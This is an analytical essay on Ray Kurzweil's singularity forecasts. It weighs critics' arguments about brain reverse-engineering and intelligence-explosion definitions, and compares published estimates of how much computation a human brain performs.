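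Kurzweil used the millionfold figure again in TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, a podcast interview available by December 2025, where he expected people to become "a million times smarter" around 2045. He rejected the idea that people would compete with AI, saying that merging with it would make them much more intelligent. In September 2026, the Hungarian news site itmania.hu still reported his forecast as a gain of up to a millionfold in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

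That month Subsense (2026) also announced that Kurzweil was joining as its product and vision advisor. The company is developing brain-computer interfaces that need no surgery, the technology on which the newer claim depends. At an event at its Palo Alto headquarters, Kurzweil said the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). He described phones and other external devices as a barrier that slows people's access to AI.

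Subsense plans to deliver charged nanoparticles to the brain through the nose. A cap containing magnetic coils would then control the particles, which would stimulate neurons in chosen areas or read their activity. These particles are closer to the tiny robots Kurzweil forecast than Neuralink's electrodes, which surgeons implant through a hole drilled in the skull.

Subsense is also at a much earlier stage than Neuralink, which has put chips into roughly a dozen people, some of whom have used them to control computers after spinal injuries. Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed at the event was a non-working mock-up. It hopes to offer a medical product first and a consumer one later. In 1999, Kurzweil expected engineers to have perfected high-bandwidth connections to the brain by 2029.

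## The critics' case that hardware does not supply the software of intelligence

Kurzweil and his critics agree that a fast computer is not automatically an intelligent one. His 2005 book calls understanding the software "even more critical" than having the hardware. In *The Singularity*, a talk from the early 2000s published on the website Edge, he said that a machine with the speed of a brain but none of its methods would be just "an extremely fast calculator". He expected engineers to develop the software about ten years after the hardware, by reverse-engineering the brain, which means scanning it, working out what each region does and writing programs that do the same.

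The 2045 date takes for granted that they will have finished this work by then. His critics think they will not.

### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), published in Technology Review, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves accept that a singularity might happen one day but expect it to be "a very long time coming". They argue that running today's software faster would not be enough. Someone has to write far more capable programs, and that requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", which scientists have barely begun to acquire. The Al Fin blog quotes much of their exchange with Kurzweil in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011).

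AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) reconstructs Allen and Greaves's case for expecting no human-level software by 2045, whether researchers try to understand the brain, duplicate one, or build something equivalent from scratch. They think duplicating a brain would also require understanding it, because a scan records the brain's parts but not how they behave. In their comparison, summarized in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not enable a programmer to simulate its flight. They also saw no sign that AI research was close to building an equivalent from scratch or that it was improving exponentially.

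They also give a reason to expect slow progress, which they call the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to make the next advance. They consider the brain an extreme case because evolution and experience have refined each of its circuits separately, whereas a chip repeats the same transistor billions of times. The economist Arnold Kling, who quotes this passage in *The Complexity Brake*, thinks the same thing happens in cancer research and macroeconomics.

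The complexity brake is plausible, but Allen and Greaves do not measure it. AI Impacts objects that without some measure of how fast brain science is moving and how far it has to go, nobody can tell whether progress will be too slow to meet a particular date. Harder problems slow a field down only if their difficulty grows faster than the effort put into them. Theories also sometimes make a subject simpler, and one of Kling's readers gives the example of Newton, who brought order to what had looked hopelessly complex.

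Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was similarly cautious in *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that people might build superintelligent AI within a century, but thought this less likely than many technologists did, because researchers had yet to answer much easier questions.

### Lanier's complaint about software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, had attacked the same assumption a decade earlier without relying on the difficulty of neuroscience. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he complains that programmers don't write much better software as computers get faster. He recalls a laptop that took an hour to index his files for searching. Ten years later, the same job ran overnight on a far faster laptop.

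Part of Lanier's explanation is that many programs need more than twice the work when the problem doubles in size. A program that compares every file with every other file has roughly four times as much to do when the number of files doubles. Large programs also accumulate old code that fits badly with new code, and a small fault can stop them altogether. Lanier granted that speech recognition and translation had improved, but he saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome all these problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

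Lanier also did not expect software to solve its problems by improving itself. In the examples he knew of, the parts of a system that change quickly can't change very much. Germs soon evolve resistance to a new drug, but would need a very long time to evolve into owls. Someone would also have to write the first program that could design its successor, and he thought people had shown no ability to do so.

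Kurzweil answered him in Edge's *One Half an Argument* by comparing the prices of speech-recognition software. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that knew a thousand words, needed three hours of training and could not follow continuous speech. By the time of the exchange, he wrote, a far better one cost $50. This is fair evidence that software improves, though some of the improvement came from the faster computers that ran the later program.

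Kurzweil gives a better example in *How to Create a Mind* (2012). He quotes a report by advisers to the US president on a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000. So software can improve much faster than hardware. But the programmers in this case knew from the start exactly what a correct answer would look like, whereas Allen and Greaves were worried about software that nobody knew how to specify.

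### Kurzweil's reply to Allen and Greaves

Kurzweil says much of the criticism he receives comes from the habit of expecting progress to be linear. This is not a good answer to Allen and Greaves, because they doubt that brain science is growing exponentially. He also points out, reasonably, that they cite his 2001 essay and ignore the arguments in his book.

Kurzweil's main reply is that the brain's design has to fit in the genome. In the response quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, he writes that the design would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes if every circuit were unique. The whole genome takes up only 800 million bytes, because human DNA has about 3.2 billion letters of four kinds and each letter takes two bits to record. Much of the genome is also repetition that a computer can compress. Kurzweil's estimates of the compressed size have varied: 23 million bytes in his reply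 to Lanier, 30 to 100 million in his 2005 book, and about 50 million in a 2010 exchange described in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010).

Fifty million bytes is 400 million bits, and a brain has about 100 trillion connections. The genome therefore has one bit for every 250,000 connections, far too few to specify them one by one, even if the exact figure is somewhat off. Kurzweil concludes that the brain must build itself by repeating a modest number of patterns. He counts about a billion pattern-recognizing units in the cortex and billions of repeated circuits in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement.

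He then argues that researchers will soon be able to see how these patterns work. By 2012, according to *How to Create a Mind*, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) could resolve details of about a tenth of a millimeter. Methods that destroy the tissue could resolve about four nanometers, enough to see individual connections, and both kinds of scanning were improving exponentially. Kurzweil says he wants researchers to learn how each type of neuron works and how groups of neurons connect, and then to use what they learn in AI, rather than copy a whole brain blindly.

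Here he concedes a good deal to Allen and Greaves, who say this kind of understanding will come slowly. Sharper scans do not guarantee it. His 2005 book cites as evidence the neuroscientist Lloyd Watts's working model, which reproduces several stages of human hearing and can locate and identify sounds. The model is impressive, but hearing is one of the easier cases because researchers can control the incoming sound and have a good idea of what the early stages are for. Nobody could write a comparable specification for the parts of the cortex used to plan a career or invent a proof.

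### What the size of the genome proves

The neurologist Steven Novella, writing on Skepticblog, notes that Kurzweil and his critic PZ Myers, a biologist, agree that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain by reading the genome. They disagree about what the genome's size implies. Novella objects that a brain never exists without interacting with an environment, so the genome can't contain all the information in a brain.

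Kurzweil can accept this, since he estimates in his own book that learning and experience make a brain about a billion times more complex than the genome. He replies to Allen that an AI system can learn from experience too. His argument depends only on a limit to the complexity of the brain's initial design. Computer scientists sometimes measure something's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and by that measure he is probably right about a newborn's brain. Besides the genome, the program would have to include the relevant physics and the chemistry of the egg cell, but these don't contain a separate instruction for each of 100 trillion connections. Allen and Greaves therefore overstate their case if they mean that evolution has shaped every circuit individually.

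But a short design can be very hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a beginner can learn them without knowing how to beat a grandmaster. Similarly, the genome encodes proteins, and it produces a brain only after enormous numbers of molecules interact over months of growth. A biologist who had all 50 million bytes would still have to work out what those interactions do.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of their connections in 1986 and the worm's genome in 1998, but they still can't fully explain how those neurons produce the worm's behavior. Its genome takes up about 25 million bytes before compression, close to Kurzweil's lower estimate for the compressed human genome. If genome size were a good guide to how hard a nervous system is to understand, the worm's nervous system and the human brain would be about equally hard to understand.

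Repetition helps, since a researcher who understands one circuit in the cerebellum has a head start on billions of others. The Al Fin blog warns against assuming that the rest of the brain is as simple, which seems right. Two patches of cortex may start with similar wiring but come to do quite different things because they learn from different inputs. Kurzweil's argument limits how much design there is to discover without showing how long discovering it will take.

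### How developers got the software

AI developers built capable systems without waiting for the discovery. They trained general-purpose neural networks, which borrow little from the brain beyond the idea of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. To make a language model, developers start with a network whose connection strengths are random. A training program feeds it a passage of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. After training on trillions of words, the network can produce fluent text on almost any subject. Developers then train it further on people's judgments of its answers and on problems, such as programming tasks, whose solutions a computer can check.

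No one wrote out the rules that such a model follows, and researchers still understand only parts of what goes on inside it. Google researchers developed its usual design, the transformer, in 2017 while working on machine translation, not by scanning a brain region. The stall that Allen and Greaves expected did not occur. By 2026, models of this general kind were writing complex software and proving mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for generations.

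They had considered the possibility of building intelligence from scratch, but they thought that it too required a deep understanding of cognition. Within days, Lincoln Cannon replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. Cannon had brain scanning in mind, so he was wrong about the method, but he was right that understanding need not come first, since evolution produced human brains without it.

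In his essay, Lanier dismissed the hope that someone could run a neural network on Linux, wait for Moore's law to make it huge and fast, and see it achieve an insight. Developers have since done more or less this, and the resulting models now write code, though whether ability grows in proportion to computation is a separate question. But his qualification about unforeseen intellectual achievements holds up well. The transformer was one such achievement, and developers needed others to train very large networks reliably. They also needed an enormous supply of text, which people had already written for other reasons.

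The critics' main mistake was to treat hardware and software as separate. Training uses computation to search for connection strengths that work, and those strengths serve as the software that Allen and Greaves expected programmers to write. Cheap computation therefore supplied a good part of the software, though only with the right training method and data. The critics were right that running the old programs faster would not have made them intelligent. They were also right to worry about brittleness, since current models handle a far wider range of subjects than the systems of 2011 but still make confident mistakes that a careful person would not.

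Kurzweil's case has held up better than Allen and Greaves's on timing and worse on method. In 2012 he had already noticed that AI developers were designing systems to be effective without trying to imitate the brain. He defended Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show Jeopardy!, arguing that it had acquired most of its knowledge by reading documents such as Wikipedia. His point about compact designs also looks good in hindsight. The code that defines and trains a language model can be very short compared with the hundreds of billions of connection strengths that training produces, much as a small genome produces a brain that holds far more information.

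Kurzweil's forecast of human-level software by 2029 relied on reverse-engineering the brain, which has gone much more slowly than he expected. In 2024 a large collaboration published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. If the 2029 date proves roughly right, Kurzweil will deserve credit for expecting cheap computation to make intelligent software possible soon, but much less for his account of where the software would come from.

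The complexity brake may still matter for Kurzweil's later claim that people will multiply their intelligence by connecting the neocortex to computers. Developers can train a language model without knowing how a brain stores a memory, but engineers who want to connect artificial neurons to a person's brain must send signals that the existing neurons can use. Trained networks may help here too. Some brain implants already use them to translate recorded neural activity into cursor movements, without a full theory of how the brain plans a movement. But moving a cursor is a very small part of what Kurzweil has in mind.

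## The case for defining the threshold by ability or self-improvement

Allen and Greaves doubted that anyone would build a machine of human intelligence by 2045. Other writers expected machines far more intelligent than people, and some expected them sooner than Kurzweil did. These writers define the threshold by what a machine can do, above all whether it can design a better machine, rather than by calculations per second.

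### Machines that design machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

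He had already described the mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), but with a lower threshold. In that paper, the explosion begins once a machine is good enough to be put to work on designing a better one. A machine that designed AI systems better than any engineer but wrote bad novels would not meet the 1965 definition, but it could still start the explosion.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, sets out the argument in steps. People build AI of at least human level. Someone then extends it to AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI+ leads through successive generations to AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that a gain in intelligence always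 brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

If the thesis is false, the intelligence explosion may die out. Chalmers imagines a 10 percent gain in intelligence that leads to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation and 2.5 percent in the one after. If the gains kept halving forever, the total improvement would be only about 21 percent. Nobody has measured how design ability responds to intelligence at these levels, so the argument has a gap much like the one in Kurzweil's growth equations.

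Chalmers also shows that the argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that improve along with it. People would care about the explosion because of those other abilities, such as doing science or building weapons, and whether each would improve with the first is a separate question. This makes the claim easier to test than one about intelligence in general, and the claim does not depend on calculations per second.

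### Faster minds and better minds

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose engineers need two years to double the speed of computers, and machines of human ability then take over the work. Their first doubling also takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so speed would become infinite within four years if there were no physical limits.

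Chalmers does not count greater speed alone as greater intelligence, so machines could go through all this without becoming any more intelligent. In his combined example, each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10 percent more intelligent. After thirty generations, the machines would be a billion times as fast but only about seventeen times as intelligent. The 10 percent is invented, but the example shows how a billionfold gain in computing could come with a far smaller gain in intelligence.

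*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) had drawn a similar distinction. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weak superhumanity" and thought that strong superhumanity would take more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight, and presumably it would not. A fast human mind is more promising, because people record what they learn and build on it, and a thousand years of ordinary human thought has produced a great deal.

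In 1965, Good also made guesses about hardware. He guessed that electronic pulses would come a million times as fast as the brain's, but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", carrying out a huge number of operations at once. He expected the first one to use vast artificial neural circuitry. These were predictions about how engineers would build the machine, and he left them out of its definition.

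### What a billionfold increase would buy

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, summarizes his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, and it need not be faster than they are.

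Kurzweil estimates a brain's capacity at 10^16 calculations per second (cps), so his threshold of 10^35 cps is the capacity of 10^19 brains. If developers had software that ran a humanlike mind on 10^16 cps, they could choose between running more minds and running faster ones.

| Speed of each mind | Number of minds | Time for a thousand years of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 10^19 | 1,000 years |
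| 10,000 times faster | 10^15 | 5 weeks |
| A million times faster | 10^13 | 9 hours |
| Ten million times faster | 10^12 | 53 minutes |

The table stops at ten million because Bostrom estimates that transistors are about that many times faster than neurons. Many thoughts are chains of steps that each depend on the one before, so adding processors does not speed them up. Even at ten million times human speed, there would be a trillion minds, or a hundred for each of Kurzweil's ten billion people. A billionfold increase in computation could therefore make minds much faster, but much of it would have to go into running more of them.

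Bostrom illustrates the value of having more minds with MegaEarth, a planet with a million times our population and the same technology. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 such geniuses alive at once. By the same arithmetic, 10^19 minds would include a billion of them. A group that large would do best on problems that divide into parts whose solutions can be checked separately, but Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce *In Search of Lost Time*.

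Total computation is least informative about the quality of intelligence. Bostrom thinks elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, and he attributes much of human achievement to specific features of the human brain. People have talents, such as complex language, that other apes lack. A machine with a similar kind of talent that people lack might be superintelligent with no more computing power than one human brain.

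Bostrom also argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, which gives Kurzweil some support. A trillion fast minds would presumably work out how to make a better mind. But this assumes that the machines are already running minds, and the number of calculations per second can't establish that.

### How the definitions come apart

An AI system running on 10^20 cps would have, on Kurzweil's figures, the capacity of ten thousand brains, or a millionth of humanity's total. If it did better work than any scientist, lawyer or novelist, and designed an even better successor, Good would say that the decisive machine had arrived, and Vinge and Chalmers would say much the same. Yet the system would have only a quadrillionth of the computing capacity that Kurzweil's threshold requires.

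The successors might not need new hardware either. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a software explosion, in which AI-driven improvements to software are enough to keep progress accelerating. In the other two types, AI also has to improve chip technology, or both chip technology and chip production. If a software explosion is possible, machines could become vastly more capable while the world's total calculations per second hardly changed.

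In the opposite case, factories would produce 10^35 cps of new hardware in a year, and customers would use it all for video, games, spreadsheets and weather forecasts. That would meet Kurzweil's numerical threshold but none of the other definitions.

Bitcoin mining already shows, on a smaller scale, that computing capacity can grow without matching intelligence. By late 2025, the machines that mine Bitcoin were testing about 10^21 numbers a second in search of ones that win a reward. Each test takes a few thousand simple operations, so together the machines performed a few times 10^24 operations per second. By Kurzweil's estimate, that is the capacity of a few hundred million human brains, but nobody thinks the machines have the intelligence of that many people.

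Kurzweil would probably give the same answer he gives about the rock: the computation has to be organized in the right way. But the obvious way to check this is to see what the computer can do, which is the test Good proposed.

Vinge describes a future in which the hardware is superb and nothing ever "wakes up". He thought it might look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress. Hardware stops improving in this future because people can't automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. If Vinge is right about that, the world might never produce 10^35 cps in a year without superhuman designers, and Kurzweil's threshold would come after the event it is supposed to mark.

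### Extending the curve past human designers

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained on the institute's blog that people were mixing together three separate ideas of the singularity. He described a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

He placed Kurzweil in the "accelerating change" school, which holds that technology helps create more technology, so change speeds up. In its strong form, this school holds that progress follows smooth curves, which let forecasters date future technologies fairly precisely. The "event horizon" school, which he associated with Vinge, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than new gadgets would. In its strong form, it holds that nobody less intelligent can predict that future at all. The "intelligence explosion" school, where he put Good and himself, holds that smarter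 minds will make themselves smarter still and, in its strong form, that they will do so extremely fast.

Yudkowsky thinks the three core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. He gives the example of a forecaster who extends today's Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099.

Kurzweil's date is open to the same objection. He expects human-level machines by 2029, then extends the curve for another sixteen years. In his formula, the doubling time for price-performance falls only from about ten months to just over eight during that period, which barely reflects the change from human engineers to much faster machine ones. If Yudkowsky is right about the feedback, progress should outpace the curve, and 2045 is probably too late.

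In the 2005 book, Kurzweil responds to critics who object that progress can't keep accelerating because people would be unable to keep up with it. He replies that machines will take over from people, allowing the trend to continue. On his view, the curve already includes the effect of machine designers. This is consistent, but he gives no reason why machine designers should speed up progress by just enough to keep it on a curve that human designers established.

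Vinge's objection is more radical, since he describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of this objection with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. To know where it will move, you would have to play as well as it does. But this doesn't seem to rule out every forecast, because a weak player who can't predict a single move can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Perhaps Kurzweil can likewise predict that superhuman machines will have a great deal of computing power without knowing what they will use it for. An exact total is harder to predict because it depends on the machines' decisions, and they might write better programs instead of building more chips.

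Yudkowsky also rejects an older definition of the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest. He asks what makes that moment interesting apart from its definition, and what would follow from it. Those questions can be answered for Good's definition, because a machine that surpasses people at design can be expected to design a better machine. It is much harder to say what follows from a year's new computers being able to perform 10^35 calculations per second rather than, say, 10^33.

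### Putting a date on an ability

Kurzweil has one large advantage over these writers because his threshold is a quantity. He can plot computing per dollar over a century and extend the line, and an auditor with good sales records could settle whether the world had made 10^35 cps of hardware in a year. Nobody can plot "surpasses us at everything", and because machines acquire abilities unevenly, people may disagree about whether it has happened even after the fact.

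The writers who define the transition by ability have mostly made poor predictions of its date or declined to predict one. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, an estimate he later abandoned. Chalmers himself said human-level AI could take centuries, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. The Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organization was then called, said it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur, and suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that Moore's law would not solve.

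Vinge was bolder, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and Yudkowsky also used hardware trends for the estimate he later abandoned. So even people who define the singularity by ability have used computation to estimate its date. This is sensible if ability rises with computation, which has to be established separately. A forecaster can treat hardware growth as evidence that superhuman machines are coming without defining the singularity as a particular amount of computation.

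Kurzweil is also closer to Good than one might expect from his billionfold threshold. His 2005 book quotes Good's definition and Vinge's account of runaway progress, and he too expects machines to redesign themselves. He and Good differ mainly over how to tell when the transition has arrived. On Kurzweil's timetable, the cycle of redesign could begin in the 2030s, long before the computers built in a single year have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

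## How much computation does a human brain perform?

Kurzweil's threshold, unlike Good's definition, depends on how much computation a human brain performs. He puts one brain at 10^16 calculations per second (cps), and any error in that figure carries over to his total for all humanity and so to the threshold. Other published figures range from 10^12 to 10^43, mostly because they estimate the computation needed to reproduce different things.

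### Three programs scaled up to a whole brain

Kurzweil bases his figure on functional simulation, in which a program does the job of a brain region without copying each of its neurons. He compares this to an implant that takes over from the pancreas by measuring glucose and releasing insulin, without imitating every pancreatic cell. He takes the computation that three such programs need and scales it up to a whole brain.

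Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied the layer of the retina that processes images. This layer detects edges and motion in about a million small patches, ten times a second. Moravec's work on robot vision suggested that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions per second for the whole layer. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the neurons in that layer, so scaling by weight gives roughly 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

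Lloyd Watts, who modeled human hearing, estimated that a program needs 10^11 cps to locate sounds as well as a person does. The brain regions that do this contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so multiplying by a thousand again gives 10^14 cps for the whole brain. Kurzweil also uses a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which required 10^8 cps, or 10^4 cps per neuron. For the brain's 10^11 neurons, that makes 10^15 cps. He then rounds up to 10^16 to be safe.

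Kurzweil says that the similar answers corroborate the method, but they do so less convincingly because he scales up the three programs by different rules, using weight for the retina and number of neurons for the other two.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) calculates what other scaling rules would give for the retina. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons turns Moravec's billion instructions per second into 10^12 to 10^13. Changing the rule for the cerebellum raises the estimate instead, because the cerebellum has about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but only a tenth of its weight. At 10^4 cps each, its 69 billion neurons would perform 7 × 10^14 cps, which scales by weight to 7 × 10^15 for the whole brain. If Kurzweil had scaled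 the retina by neurons and the cerebellum by weight, the two estimates would have differed by a factor of at least 700 instead of ten.

Moravec sensibly used weight, because neurons in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed, so a neuron count would understate the computation in the rest of the brain. But Kurzweil counts neurons in the cerebellum, where they are also tightly packed.

It is also unclear how much of a region's work each program does. Besides finding edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be and adapts to huge changes in light. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the signals that the retina's output cells send to the brain. Carlsmith estimates that two of these networks, extended to a whole retina, would need 10^13 and 10^14 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure.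 Scaling these up to the whole brain gives between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s. With Moravec's program included, estimates based on the retina alone range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith gives the higher retinal figures little weight, because the networks may be much larger than necessary and because predicting every signal is harder than finding edges. He also applies the method to vision in the cortex, using a program that labels photographs about as accurately as people do. Running it ten times a second, roughly the rate at which people can recognize images, takes 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up, he guesses what share of the visual cortex's work consists of labeling images, and how much more computation the program would need to be as reliable as a person. These guesses, which he calls "very made-up", give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

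Each of Kurzweil's three calculations assumes that its program does everything the corresponding brain region does and that the rest of the brain works in a similar way. If brain regions generally do much more than the programs, all three results are too low, but they could still agree. Their agreement is some evidence that he made no large error in any one calculation, but it doesn't test the assumptions they share.

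### Counting the signals between neurons

Kurzweil also estimates the computation needed for neuron-level simulation, which reproduces the behavior of each neuron and connection. He multiplies 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each to get 10^14 connections. Each connection needs about five milliseconds to reset, so it can pass on some 200 signals a second, and the whole brain about 10^16. He allows 1,000 calculations per signal to capture the complicated ways in which signals interact inside the receiving neuron, which brings the total to 10^19 cps. He thinks a program might need this much to copy a particular person's memories and personality, but that 10^16 cps is enough to match human intelligence.

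The figure of 200 signals a second is a maximum, and neurons average far fewer. Carlsmith puts the average between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, largely because of the energy signals use. He cites a calculation that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 signals a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

Kurzweil rates computers at full capacity, but brains shouldn't be rated the same way. A computer can run at full capacity for as long as it has power, whereas a brain has nowhere near enough energy to fire all its neurons 200 times a second. At realistic rates, Kurzweil's 10^14 connections pass on between 10^13 and 10^14 signals a second. At 1,000 calculations per signal, the total is between 10^16 and 10^17 cps, which helps Kurzweil's case by removing most of the gap between his two estimates.

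Carlsmith builds his own estimate the same way, but allows for 10^14 to 10^15 connections and one to 100 operations per signal. One operation is enough if a signal only raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount. A hundred operations allow for an effect that changes over time, and he makes a similar allowance for learning. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

A program must also calculate when each neuron fires. That takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron in the simplest models and about a million in a standard model of how electric currents cross the cell's membrane. For 10^11 neurons, the total again ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

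The true requirement could still be higher. Some simulations update every connection a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal arrives, which takes at least 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP/s for a whole brain. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network in 2020 to reproduce a detailed model of a single neuron from the cortex, and it needed about ten million operations for each millisecond of activity. Running one such network for every neuron in the brain would take 10^21 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's upper bound of 10^19 holds only if a thousand calculations per signal are enough.

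Counting parts can also give far too high a figure. Carlsmith imagines applying the method to the Nvidia V100 as if it were an unfamiliar chip. The V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second, so counting one operation per transistor per tick would give 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times less, because a single useful operation involves a great many transistors.

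In some recordings, the activity of thousands of neighboring neurons varied in only about ten independent ways. If many neurons jointly represent one quantity, a program could store that quantity once and skip most of the individual signals. Carlsmith finds the reasons to expect a lower figure more persuasive than the reasons to expect a higher one. However, he is a philosopher by training and says that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

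### A limit from the brain's energy use

Physics provides a check that doesn't require knowing what neurons do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain uses about 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, a brain performs at most 7 × 10^21 useful operations a second.

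This is not a strict limit, because a computer can in principle calculate without erasing anything. But the brain shows few signs of working that way. A single signal from a neuron in the cortex uses more than ten billion times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. Most of the physicists and computer scientists Carlsmith quotes expected the true figure to be well below the limit, and their reasoning seems sound, at least to a non-physicist. That reasoning rules out the most extreme estimates of how much the brain computes, but it still allows figures well above Kurzweil's.

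Another approach compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts used it to estimate that the brain performs 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, assuming that brains have roughly the same ratio of communication to calculation as computers.

After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match everything a human brain can do, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent. Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 is ten times Carlsmith's first figure, which is close for an estimate based on rounding up three rough calculations.

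### How much detail a copy needs

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to copy a brain closely enough that the copy behaved like the original. Their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford, gives estimates for several levels of detail.

| What the program models | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 |
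| Single neurons exchanging signals | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity in each part of every neuron | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of the chemicals in each part | 10^25 |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10^26 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 |

Each step down the table means more objects to track, more frequent updates or both. For example, modeling the electrical activity takes 10^22 operations per second because it involves 10^15 small compartments, each updated 10,000 times a second with about 1,000 operations per update. These estimates are very rough. The table lists 10^18 for single neurons, but its own inputs of 10^15 connections, 1,000 updates a second and ten operations per update multiply to 10^19.

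The right row depends partly on biology and partly on what the copy is for. In an informal poll, people who attended the workshop behind the roadmap mostly expected the necessary detail to lie between the rows for 10^18 and 10^25, but they were not a random sample of neuroscientists. Future of Humanity Institute researchers distinguish a copy with the full range of human behavior and learning from one that also keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. Kurzweil's threshold requires neither kind of copy, because a machine could match human abilities without working like a brain.

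Later work has not narrowed the range much. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) still quotes the roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30 to show how uncertain the answer is. Its own calculations count the operations needed to run a model but leave out the computation needed to fit the model to experimental data beforehand, which may be large.

### Estimates since 2025

Several recent papers give estimates close to Kurzweil's, but they don't independently confirm his figure, because they build on an earlier estimate by Carlsmith. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. It notes that neurons don't do arithmetic, so any figure depends on how their activity is translated into operations. One could count an operation every time a neuron could fire, or count everything needed to model the cell. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, also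 starts from Carlsmith's estimate. Because brains are efficient, it raises the figure to about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the hardest human tasks, with a hundredfold uncertainty in either direction.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 operations per second, as Kurzweil did, within a range of 10^15 to 10^17. It draws partly on Sandberg and Bostrom, and treats the number as a convenient unit, without claiming that a computer of that speed would reproduce a mind. It seems right to treat Kurzweil's figure the same way.

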